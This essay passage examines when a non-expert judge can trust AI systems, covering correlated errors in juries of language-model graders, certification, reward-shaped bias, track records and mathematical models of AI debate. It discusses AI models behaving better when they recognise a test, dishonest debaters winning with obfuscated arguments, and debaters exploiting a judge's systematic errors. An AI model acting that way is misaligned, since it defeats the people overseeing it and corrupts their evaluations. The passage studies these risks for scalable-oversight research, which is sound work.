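The relevant kind of independence is *conditional independence*, meaning that the experts' errors are unrelated given the truth. Two good experts will often agree just because both tend to be right, and this doesn't reduce the value of their agreement. Goldman describes two ways for expert Y to be at least partly independent of expert X in this sense. Y might reach the belief without relying on X, for example by witnessing the same event or running a separate experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections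 X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent of each other until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejects this because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third parties, even if neither has influenced the other. The same worry applies to language models, which may have learned from much the same text.

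### Can a dependent opinion count?

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's examples are unconvincing and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he gives the practice a qualified defence. He also rejects the general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing.

An argument by Jennifer Lackey shows how he could be right about the principle. In the version Barnett discusses in *Belief Dependence*, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first made sure that Beth is good at logic, an onlooker can learn something about Beth from his copying, and so about her answer.

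For example, suppose Beth is equally likely to be a good logician, who gets 90% of such questions right, or a guesser, who gets 50% right. Without other evidence, her answer has a 70% chance of being right. If Chad copies good logicians 80% of the time and guessers 40% of the time, learning that he copied Beth raises that chance to about 77%, even though he never looked at the problem.

The formula still holds in this case. Right answers come more often from good logicians, so Chad is more likely to copy Beth when she is right, and the second fraction is about 1.4. The case does refute the looser claim that a belief adds nothing if someone else's belief caused it. So the objection to the principle seems to succeed only if "dependent" describes where a belief came from, rather than the probabilities, which are what matter to a judge.

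Barnett also describes a case in which people don't copy each other, but the larger group still deserves no more trust. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people use the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions, because after hearing one of them, the onlooker could have predicted what the rest would say. Barnett concludes that agreement we could have predicted with certainty is worth no more than a single opinion. Language models that have learned the same method could likewise make the same mistake without consulting each other.

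### Juries of language models

Developers often ask several language models to grade an answer and then take the majority verdict. Researchers call these models judges, but "jurors" is clearer here because anyone who relies on the verdict is treating the models as the novice treats a group of experts.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited such juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Their main panel had four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model. One of the tests, LLMBar, is an adversarial set of 419 pairs of answers, designed to mislead graders. Some juries consisted of several samples from a single model, drawn with enough randomness that they could differ, and others combined different models.

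For the single-model juries, the estimated correlation between jurors' errors on LLMBar was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the jurors always err together.

A standard formula converts such figures into votes. If *n* jurors have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

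*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent jurors. Seven jurors at *r* = 0.95 are worth 7/6.7, or about one. At *r* = 0.68 they are worth about 1.4. However many jurors we add, the result never exceeds 1/*r*.

The accuracy figures on LLMBar also suggest that the votes are correlated. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent votes missed by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8. Going from one sample to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is weaker evidence. The model scored slightly below chance with one sample, so independent votes wouldn't have helped it either.

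Repeated samples of one model are much like the guru's followers, so a high correlation isn't very surprising. Yang and colleagues found that their juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict, and concluded that combining model families isn't enough when all the jurors get the same prompt.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested mixed juries in more detail, with nine models from seven families. In the main test, the jurors read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine jurors equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent jurors with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Human annotators were also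 far from independent, but across three datasets they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators.

In this test, an answer counts as right if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the models interpreting an ambiguous task in the same way, especially as they labeled too many pairs contradictory. But those errors would still mislead a judge who wants to know what people would say.

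Agreement among these jurors was still somewhat informative. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. A split was therefore a reason for doubt, but a unanimous verdict did not provide the near-certainty that it would have if the nine jurors had voted independently.

Other panels were also worth fewer independent votes than they had members, though the size of the gap varied. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping products with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which together were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so variety helped somewhat, and this panel did outperform each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten jurors were worth 3.51 votes, and changing the model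 family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

Even models that work differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, three recent language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%.

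We can put this figure into Goldman's second fraction. If the language models agreed with all of Jev's correct confident answers, their agreement would multiply the odds that a confident answer is right by 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A judge who already gave that answer a 0.80 probability of being right would have almost no reason to trust it more.

In some designs, a critic says whether it agrees with another model's answer. A judge who treats the critic's agreement as a fully independent second opinion will probably be overconfident, though it may still be worth looking harder when the critic disagrees. To confirm the answer, she needs evidence from a different method. If the answer is code, running it is more likely to provide that evidence than having a second model read it.

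### Who could certify a machine

Most patients rely on the medical school and the licensing board rather than checking their surgeon's record themselves. Goldman calls those who assess other people's expertise meta-experts. He treats credentials as another form of agreement, because authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. If those methods or propositions are mistaken, the authorities certify people who have learned the same mistakes. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession put great weight on credentials even though the science cast serious doubt on its members' expertise.

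The novice also has to decide whether to trust the certifier, which is the original problem again. A second certifier could vouch for the first, but would need someone to vouch for them too. Goldman stops this regress with track records. If a novice can see for herself that a few people are usually right, she can reasonably place some trust in the people they train or recommend.

Human specialists can play this part for an AI system as long as they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for agreed thresholds of competence for each domain before developers deploy a system widely. Experts would supervise tests of whether the system meets these thresholds, including attempts to make it fail.

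They also propose digital credentials that record who owns or developed a system, which version of the model it runs and what data it mainly learned from. These would stop one system from passing itself off as another. But they certify only identity and permission, so a judge could know exactly which model she was talking to without knowing whether it was right about hearsay.

The regress returns once a system is better than every available examiner. Marchal and colleagues say that evaluators would then have to judge the process rather than the accuracy of the answers, for example by asking whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. But an examiner who knows less than the system is a novice too. If she judges plausibility by how well the system explains itself, she faces the same difficulty as a layperson watching experts argue, and her certificate gives other novices little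 extra reason to trust the system. Consistency and testability are safer to rely on, because an examiner can sometimes find a contradiction or run a test without being able to answer the question herself.

A second AI system could examine the first, but the jury studies suggest that it may make the same mistakes it is supposed to find. The developer could examine its own system and would know more about it than anyone else, but it has a commercial interest in a favorable result.

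### What the arguer stands to gain

That last worry falls under Goldman's next source of evidence, the experts' interests. If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. This suggests that a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when a company sponsored the study. The gap doesn't measure dishonesty, though, because part of it may come from companies choosing to fund work on more promising drugs.

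Experts' interests are often easy to discover, which helps a novice decide whom to trust. But both experts may have something to gain, and Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. Other members of the field would then confirm the biased claim, and the novice couldn't easily tell how much weight to give their support. An expert with nothing to gain may still be biased. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which judges, doctors and other professionals were susceptible to much the same cognitive biases as novices, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed.

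A language model has no salary or reputation to protect. In setting out the case for deferring to AI, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) mentions that freedom from social and economic pressure may reduce conflicts of interest. A model's closest equivalent to a stake is probably the reward its developers used in training. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so even if the model doesn't want anything, a reward that differs from accuracy can distort its answers much as a fee can distort an expert's.

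Similarly, Marchal and colleagues say that current systems pursue accuracy largely as a means to other ends. For example, a model may check that a citation exists because this helps its output meet a factuality criterion that earns reward.

To use a model's training as evidence, a judge would have to know what the reward measured. If the reward came from an answer key, training favoured correct answers, at least on questions that have one. If it came from people's ratings, training favoured answers that raters liked. The judge may resemble those raters, in which case training would also have favoured answers that convince her, whether or not they are correct. Because many developers train on ratings, models from different companies could share this bias.

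When two copies of a model debate, the judge can't use their interests to choose between them, because both copies have had the same training. If developers reward each side for winning, each has a stake in its own case, as a hired advocate does. The judge can discount both equally, but that doesn't help her decide which to believe. The opposed rewards are still useful, because each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

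### Track records and how far they reach

A novice can judge a track record by claims she can check later, like Goldman's eclipse prediction. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, she can infer that he has information or methods she lacks, without becoming an expert herself. She can assess a repairer in the same way, because she can tell whether the air conditioner works again.

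Luck is a poor explanation for a correct answer when there were many possible answers. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in a thousand attempts, but someone guessing which one of ten thousand medicines is effective will be right only once in ten thousand attempts, even though that is a single question.

Mizrahi argues that this confidence is misplaced, because studies of forecasting, diagnosis and similar tasks often find that experts do no better than novices or chance. If so, a novice shouldn't assume that a recognised expert has a good record. But we know about these failures because someone kept records of how experts performed, so the findings are a reason to check an expert's record instead of relying on their reputation.

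Track records are easier to establish for AI systems than for people. A juror can't easily look up how often an expert witness has been right, but a tester can ask a model thousands of questions and publish the results. The judge can then consult the same model that was tested, provided the developer hasn't changed it.

A model's record on questions people can check may not be a good guide to its accuracy on questions nobody can check. We trust the prediction of an eclipse in 2130 because people have confirmed other predictions from the same theory. It is less clear that a language model's correct answers share a source in this way. Developers can easily train a model on problems with checkable answers, because a program can supply the reward. The model's record may therefore come from the questions on which training corrected it most, and so overstate its accuracy on the rest.

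Even among questions that people can grade, a model's ability on one set doesn't always carry over to another. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model was right 67.8% of the time on LLMBar, and the smallest 46.3%. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, the largest scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. A judge who had seen only the LLMBar results would have had good evidence that the larger model was the better grader, but its advantage didn't extend to PandaLM.

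A judge who relies on a system's record also assumes that the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A model that could tell tests from ordinary use might likewise do well on tests and worse elsewhere, even if nobody intended it.

More testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether a system is careful only when it recognises a test. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a system behaves this way. Such a system would be right 95% of the time on tests and 50% of the time in use, while an ordinary one would be right 95% of the time in both. She should therefore expect the system to be right 90.5% of the time in use. If it then gets 95% of another thousand test questions right, her 10% estimate shouldn't change, because both kinds of system were equally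 likely to produce that result (a likelihood ratio of 1).

It would be better to check a random sample of the system's real work after it has answered, since nothing in those questions would show that they were going to be checked. This would reveal whether the system behaves differently in tests than in real use, as long as somebody could eventually check the answers. On questions that nobody can ever check, the judge would still be extrapolating from the ones that somebody can.

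### When philosophers would let a user defer

Even when an AI system has a good record, a judge has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange calls the equivalent view about AI systems *AI preemptionism*.

A judge can become more accurate by deferring to a stronger system. Suppose the system is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, the judge is right about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 of every 100 questions (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), and the system will be right on 36 of those. If the judge can't tell which six are the exceptions, she will be less accurate when she favors her own answers over the system's.

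Lange nevertheless rejects the view, and he thinks the usual objections to it apply more strongly to machines than to people. A system that is usually right may seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered whatever they know. It may also shape what they read, which makes it hard to notice that it has misled them. A system may also give no reasons for its output, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning may have no other reasoning to rely on.

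He proposes that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others. In practice, the user should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider

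This is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. A novice with no relevant reasons of her own defers whenever the first three conditions are absent. The fourth condition is most useful to people who know something specific about the case, such as a nurse who knows that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed on the chart.

Taken literally, the third condition would never let the judge defer to either side in a debate where experimenters assign the positions, because one copy of the model will always disagree with the other. It makes more sense to count disagreement only when the second authority reached its own view. The jury studies suggest caution about a lack of disagreement too, because if every available model shares an error, no comparably reliable AI system will object to it.

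Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Narrow medical imaging systems may come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation. The accuracy requirement is harder to meet in scalable oversight, because nobody can validate a system on questions that nobody can check. On Lange's account, users should therefore not defer to a system on those questions, even though they are the ones where users most need help.

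Marchal and colleagues hold that a system can deserve trust if it reliably behaves in the right ways, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions. It must show competence, which includes distinguishing established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping its knowledge up to date. It must also show intellectual virtues such as truthfulness and a willingness to revise its conclusions. They consider current systems' honesty limited and brittle, and say that models are often overconfident and misjudge the limits of their knowledge.

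Their remaining requirement, falsifiability, is the most useful to a judge. On request, a system should set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion false. It must also report its reasoning faithfully, which current models often fail to do. But a statement of what would make the conclusion false can help even if the explanation is unfaithful. If a system states that its legal answer would be wrong if the speaker had had an hour to calm down, the judge can look in the record for when the remark was made. She still relies on the system for the legal rule, but she can check one fact on which the answer depends.

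Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy systems conflict, a third could examine the records of both and decide between them. This would help if the third system had a different way of finding the truth. If it had learned from the same sources as one of the others, its agreement with that system might not be independent evidence.

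## What mathematical models of debate prove about a weak judge

Nobody can build up a track record on questions that nobody can check. A mathematical proof could provide some of the assurance that a track record would, by showing that the true answer wins under certain rules even when the judge could never have found it herself. Computer scientists have proved several results of this kind about debate, all for idealised debaters and judges.

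### The 2018 model

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game in which one debater's gain is always the other's loss. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, each choose an answer to the question before they start arguing, and they may choose the same one. Many later experimenters instead assigned the sides.

In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, in which each debater picks the reply that most damages the other's case, and not a full comparison of the two places. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer.

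To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time* and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. A question of 100 symbols might then take 100², or 10,000, operations. If the work instead doubled with every extra symbol, the same question could take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, operations, far too many for any computer.

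The problems this judge can decide depend on how much help she gets. Alone, she can decide the problems in P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one arguer gives her a proposed solution, she can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as a conference schedule without conflicts. If two debaters argue in front of her, and the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, she can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who would win a board game with a limited number of moves, even if there are too many possible games to list. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

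The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to restate any PSPACE problem in the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply …", ending in a check that takes polynomial time. Such a statement also describes a game between Alice and Bob. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always stop her. The judge only has to do the final check. Similarly, a beginner can count the score after a game of Go between two masters without understanding any of their moves.

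### A thousand steps and one check

For example, suppose Alice reports the closing balance of an account after 1,000 days. Each day is one step, which adds interest on the previous day's balance and then subtracts any payment. Bob says her figure is wrong. The judge has time to work out only one step.

Alice must first state the balance after step 500, and Bob compares it with the correct figure. If hers is wrong, he disputes the first half of the calculation; otherwise, he disputes the second. Either way, the disputed stretch now begins with a correct balance and ends with an incorrect one. Alice then states the balance in the middle of that stretch, Bob chooses a half again, and they continue until one step is left. This takes ten rounds, because halving 1,024 steps ten times leaves one.

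Suppose Alice's mistake is at step 618. Her balance after step 500 is right, so Bob disputes the second half. Her balances after steps 750 and 625 are wrong, so he disputes the earlier half each time. After seven more choices, only step 618 remains. Both debaters accept that the balance before it was 2,000 dollars. The judge can add that day's interest of 1 dollar and subtract the payment of 150 dollars herself. The new balance should be 1,851 dollars, but Alice has written 1,951.

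The judge now has direct justification for believing that step 618 is wrong, without having to trust either debater. This doesn't directly show that the closing balance is wrong, because a later mistake could have cancelled this one out. She infers that the balance is wrong from the rules of the game. An honest Alice would have got every step right, so Bob could never have led the judge to a faulty one.

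The judge is in a weaker position if Alice's balance was right and Bob challenged it anyway. She checks the step Bob has chosen, finds nothing wrong and declares Alice the winner, having checked only one of the 1,000 steps. She trusts the other 999 because Bob could have led her to any step and would have won by finding a mistake, yet this was the best he could do. Her reason is *second-order*, meaning that it concerns someone's abilities or reasons rather than the account itself.

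How good this reason is depends on Bob. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and let *f* be the probability that Bob would lead her to a mistake if there were one. A correct balance always survives his challenge, and an incorrect one survives with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that a surviving balance is correct is therefore

1 / (2 − *f*).

If Bob never misses a mistake, the judge can be certain. If he finds 90% of them, she should be about 91% confident. If he has no chance of finding one, she should stay at 50%, even after watching the whole debate and checking its last step correctly.

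### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem in effect sets *f* to 1. It assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, so they can always find a flaw if one exists. Outside the theorem, Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say can only be tested case by case. The idea that truth is easier to defend also came up with Goldman's experts.

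The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the final step, which may not require her to understand the subject. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debate ends in category theory, a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that there is only one "forgetful functor", that it has only one "left adjoint", and that the "free functor" is that left adjoint, but Alice denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice has contradicted herself.

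Here the judge has checked the inference but not its three premises. She accepts the premises because both debaters do, which is again second-order evidence. Their agreement is good evidence if a debater would have gained by denying a false premise, but poor evidence if both debaters are copies of a model that believes the false premise. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

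Each step must also have a single correct result. If the account were a simulation of share prices with some randomness in every step, Alice could choose the random outcomes. She could make each daily movement plausible but the whole sequence extremely improbable, and Bob would have no single step to dispute. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### When nobody can find the mistake

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI, describes debates between people over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One person defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or reinterpreted their earlier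 claims when those were attacked.

The team addressed shifting meanings with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of the later arguments. If its answer conflicts with what the opponent says now, the debater can show the judge both. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

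Irving and colleagues had already found, in a small experiment, that it helps to make a liar commit to an answer in advance. Two programs took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which judged what the digit was. The honest program won 74.4% of the games when the liar could adapt as the game went on, and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit beforehand.

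Barnes and colleagues next found that some arguments were too big for either debater to understand, a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. An *obfuscated argument* is a long, flawed argument in which neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the flaw. A dishonest debater could win with one, because under the team's rules an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw.

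In the bank account example, the guarantee fails if each step takes an hour to work out and neither debater has time for more than a few. Bob knows that the closing balance is wrong because the bank's records show a different one. But to choose the half that contains the mistake, he needs the correct balance after step 500, which would take him 500 hours to work out. He has to guess at each of the ten choices, so he reaches the faulty step in about one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge checks a sound step and Alice wins with a false answer, even if she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

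With *f* at 0.001, a failed challenge by Bob should raise the judge's confidence from 50% to only 50.03%. If she thinks Bob finds 90% of mistakes, she will raise it to 91% instead. She cannot tell from the debate which figure to use, because a sound step looks the same whether Bob chose it after a thorough search or at random.

More time would solve Bob's problem with the account, but some problems are too hard for extra time to help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which they credit to Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, though it is the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but the test he uses doesn't reveal the factors. To say which range contains one, he would have to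 factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. Both debaters therefore know that Alice's argument has a flaw but can't say where it is.

Reversing the rule, so that a long argument fails unless Alice can prove every part of it, doesn't help much. An honest Alice with a long, correct argument would then lose, and the judge could accept only the short arguments that she could have checked anyway.

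### Making Alice show all her work

One reply is to ban arguments that an honest opponent couldn't check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that an honest debater can win without much more effort than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

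They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Their example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. Paying lawyers to read the whole contract would make a single training example very expensive. Their protocols need the same number of human judgements however long the contract is, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a few sentences.

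For a calculation that takes *T* steps and uses memory *S*, the honest debaters need work on the order of *T* log *T*, and the judge needs work on the order of *S* log *T* and a constant number of human judgements. By this estimate, the honest debaters do roughly ten times as much work as the calculation itself, ignoring constant factors. Alice can't win by relying on a calculation that Bob has no time to repeat, because the theorem applies only if he has that time.

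The theorem applies only if a complete argument exists in a form that people could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. In the later prover-estimator paper, they explain that a programmer would have to document how every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a model that recognises a faulty design from experience but can't set out its reasons step by step.

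The 2023 paper also covers human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers verified their main theorem for this case in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The guarantee therefore still holds if the judge sometimes makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes are random.

### Doing without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may be unrealistic. They ask when a single arguer would be enough.

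A 1992 theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by putting randomly chosen questions to one untrusted prover. By this measure, a well-designed form of consultancy would be as powerful as debate. But the theorem requires a precise mathematical description of the problem, and it fails when the answer depends on a black box such as a person's opinion. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all problems of this kind. For example, if a result depends on 1,000 human answers all being right, the judge has to check every one unless an able opponent points her to a wrong one.

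Chen and colleagues show that a judge doesn't need an opponent if the result is *robust*, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Suppose a conclusion drawn from 1,000 human answers would stay the same with up to 5% of them wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% of the answers must be wrong, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The real protocols are more complicated because the judge also has to confirm that the arguer asked the right questions. The verdict of a clear majority of 1,000 people would be robust, but the account isn't, because one wrong step makes the closing balance wrong.

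Where this works, the judge relies much less on second-order reasons. Her confidence comes from a sample she checked herself, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone else was able or willing to object. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to demand robustness when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, so a result that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much.

### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

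*Prover-estimator debate* is a more ambitious way to handle obfuscated arguments, because Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one claim, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. A human judges the small claim at the end. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't. She can also gain if his new estimates conflict with his earlier ones, or if he agreed with her answer at the start.

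In the account example, Bob is sure that the closing balance is wrong but doesn't know where the mistake is. Alice splits the 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100. Bob says that exactly one block contains a mistake and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each block a 0.9 probability of being correct. Alice picks a block and says 0.9 is too low. She splits it into ten blocks of ten steps, and Bob divides the 0.1 probability of a mistake evenly among them, giving each a 0.99 probability of being correct. After one more split, he gives each step a probability of 0.999.

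The judge checks the step Alice has chosen. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is sound and Alice gains 0.001, while in the remaining case it is faulty and she loses 0.999. On average she gains nothing, so her obfuscated argument no longer works. To achieve this, Bob only had to be honest about how little he knew. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always find probabilities that Alice can't exploit on average, using not much more computation than she does. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so Alice has to split the account into ten blocks at a time, not 1,000.

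Bob can use the same tactic to defeat a correct argument from an honest Alice, by spreading his doubt across the steps too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose every step is right and Bob gives the same estimates. Alice knows there is no mistake, but she can only show the judge that Bob gave 0.999 to a step that deserved 1. She gains 0.001, barely more than the liar's average of zero.

The theorem therefore needs a *stability* condition. Suppose each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then gets the wrong answer with probability at most ρε, for every ε. When ρ is small, slight doubts about the smaller claims can add up to only a slight doubt about the main claim.

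The account has a ρ of 1,000 if we treat it as a single split, because a doubt of 0.001 about each step can add up to certainty that the closing balance is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a review of studies in which two thirds find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ raised to a power that grows with the number of rounds. When ρ is as large as the number of claims in each split, the method is no better at finding a mistake than choosing steps at random.

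The stability requirement excludes arguments whose conclusion depends on every step, such as long calculations and mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs for a computer to check and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Much of law and empirical science might fit that description, but a legal case can also depend on one exception to the hearsay rule.

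When stability fails, an honest estimator can still beat a false argument, so the protocol errs by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. This error is safer as long as the judge takes a rejection to mean "not shown" rather than "false". The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It gives developers a training reward that favours correct answers, but a judge can't rely on it to be right about a particular question.

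The condition is easy to get wrong, even for experts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which introduced an error into its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays well. For a function *f* of *n* bits, they write it DQC(*f*). Their main theorem is

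PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

The class on the left extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm advice of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length. The class on the right is the set of questions for which the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. By the theorem, the two classes are equal, so if an efficient debate can settle a question, some debate can settle it while the judge reads almost none of the transcript.

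The proof uses a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob names one place where it goes wrong. If the computation has 1,024 elementary steps, the judge reads ten bits to learn which step Bob means. She then reads one bit for Alice's result at that step and one for each of its two inputs, which makes 13 bits in total. The ten bits carry the same information as Bob's ten choices in the account, where each choice of a half settled one more binary digit of the step's position.

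For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of about 20 queries, however hard the problem is. This figure leaves out a constant that can matter. If checking the debate takes a computation with *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of bits in the question, the paper's bound is about 43 queries. That is still very small compared with a million, and the researchers also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, she must read at least log *n* bits, and choosing them at random would save her at most about three.

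A low query count saves human time, but it also means the judge checks little herself. After reading 13 bits, she can directly justify a view about only one step. Everything else she believes about the computation depends on Bob's ability to find the right step. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists as an open problem whether query counts can be this low when that power is limited.

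### Judges who make the same mistake every time

A judge whose mistakes are random can repeat a check, or ask several people and take the majority view. This doesn't help with a *systematic* mistake, one she would make every time. For example, she might think that the bank charges interest on the balance after the day's payment instead of before it.

Debate can make a judge's systematic mistakes more harmful, because the debaters choose which steps she checks. Suppose she misjudges 1% of the kinds of step that could come up. If she checked steps at random, she would make a mistake 1% of the time. But a dishonest Alice who knows which kinds the judge gets wrong can always put her error in one of them, and the judge will approve the faulty step even when Bob leads her to it. A dishonest Bob can likewise challenge a sound step that he knows she will reject, so her 99% accuracy gives her almost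 no protection against either debater.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, identifying good judges, changing the instructions, and training people to judge better. They also thought it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably.

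Irving returned to the subject in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The prover-estimator paper lists such errors among the problems its protocol does not solve. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Exploiting a judge's errors is called judge hacking.

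The usual argument for juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. If 11 jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. But these figures are averages, and a dishonest debater looks for steps that most jurors get wrong. A jury is safe from exploitation only if most jurors would be right about each step a debater could present.

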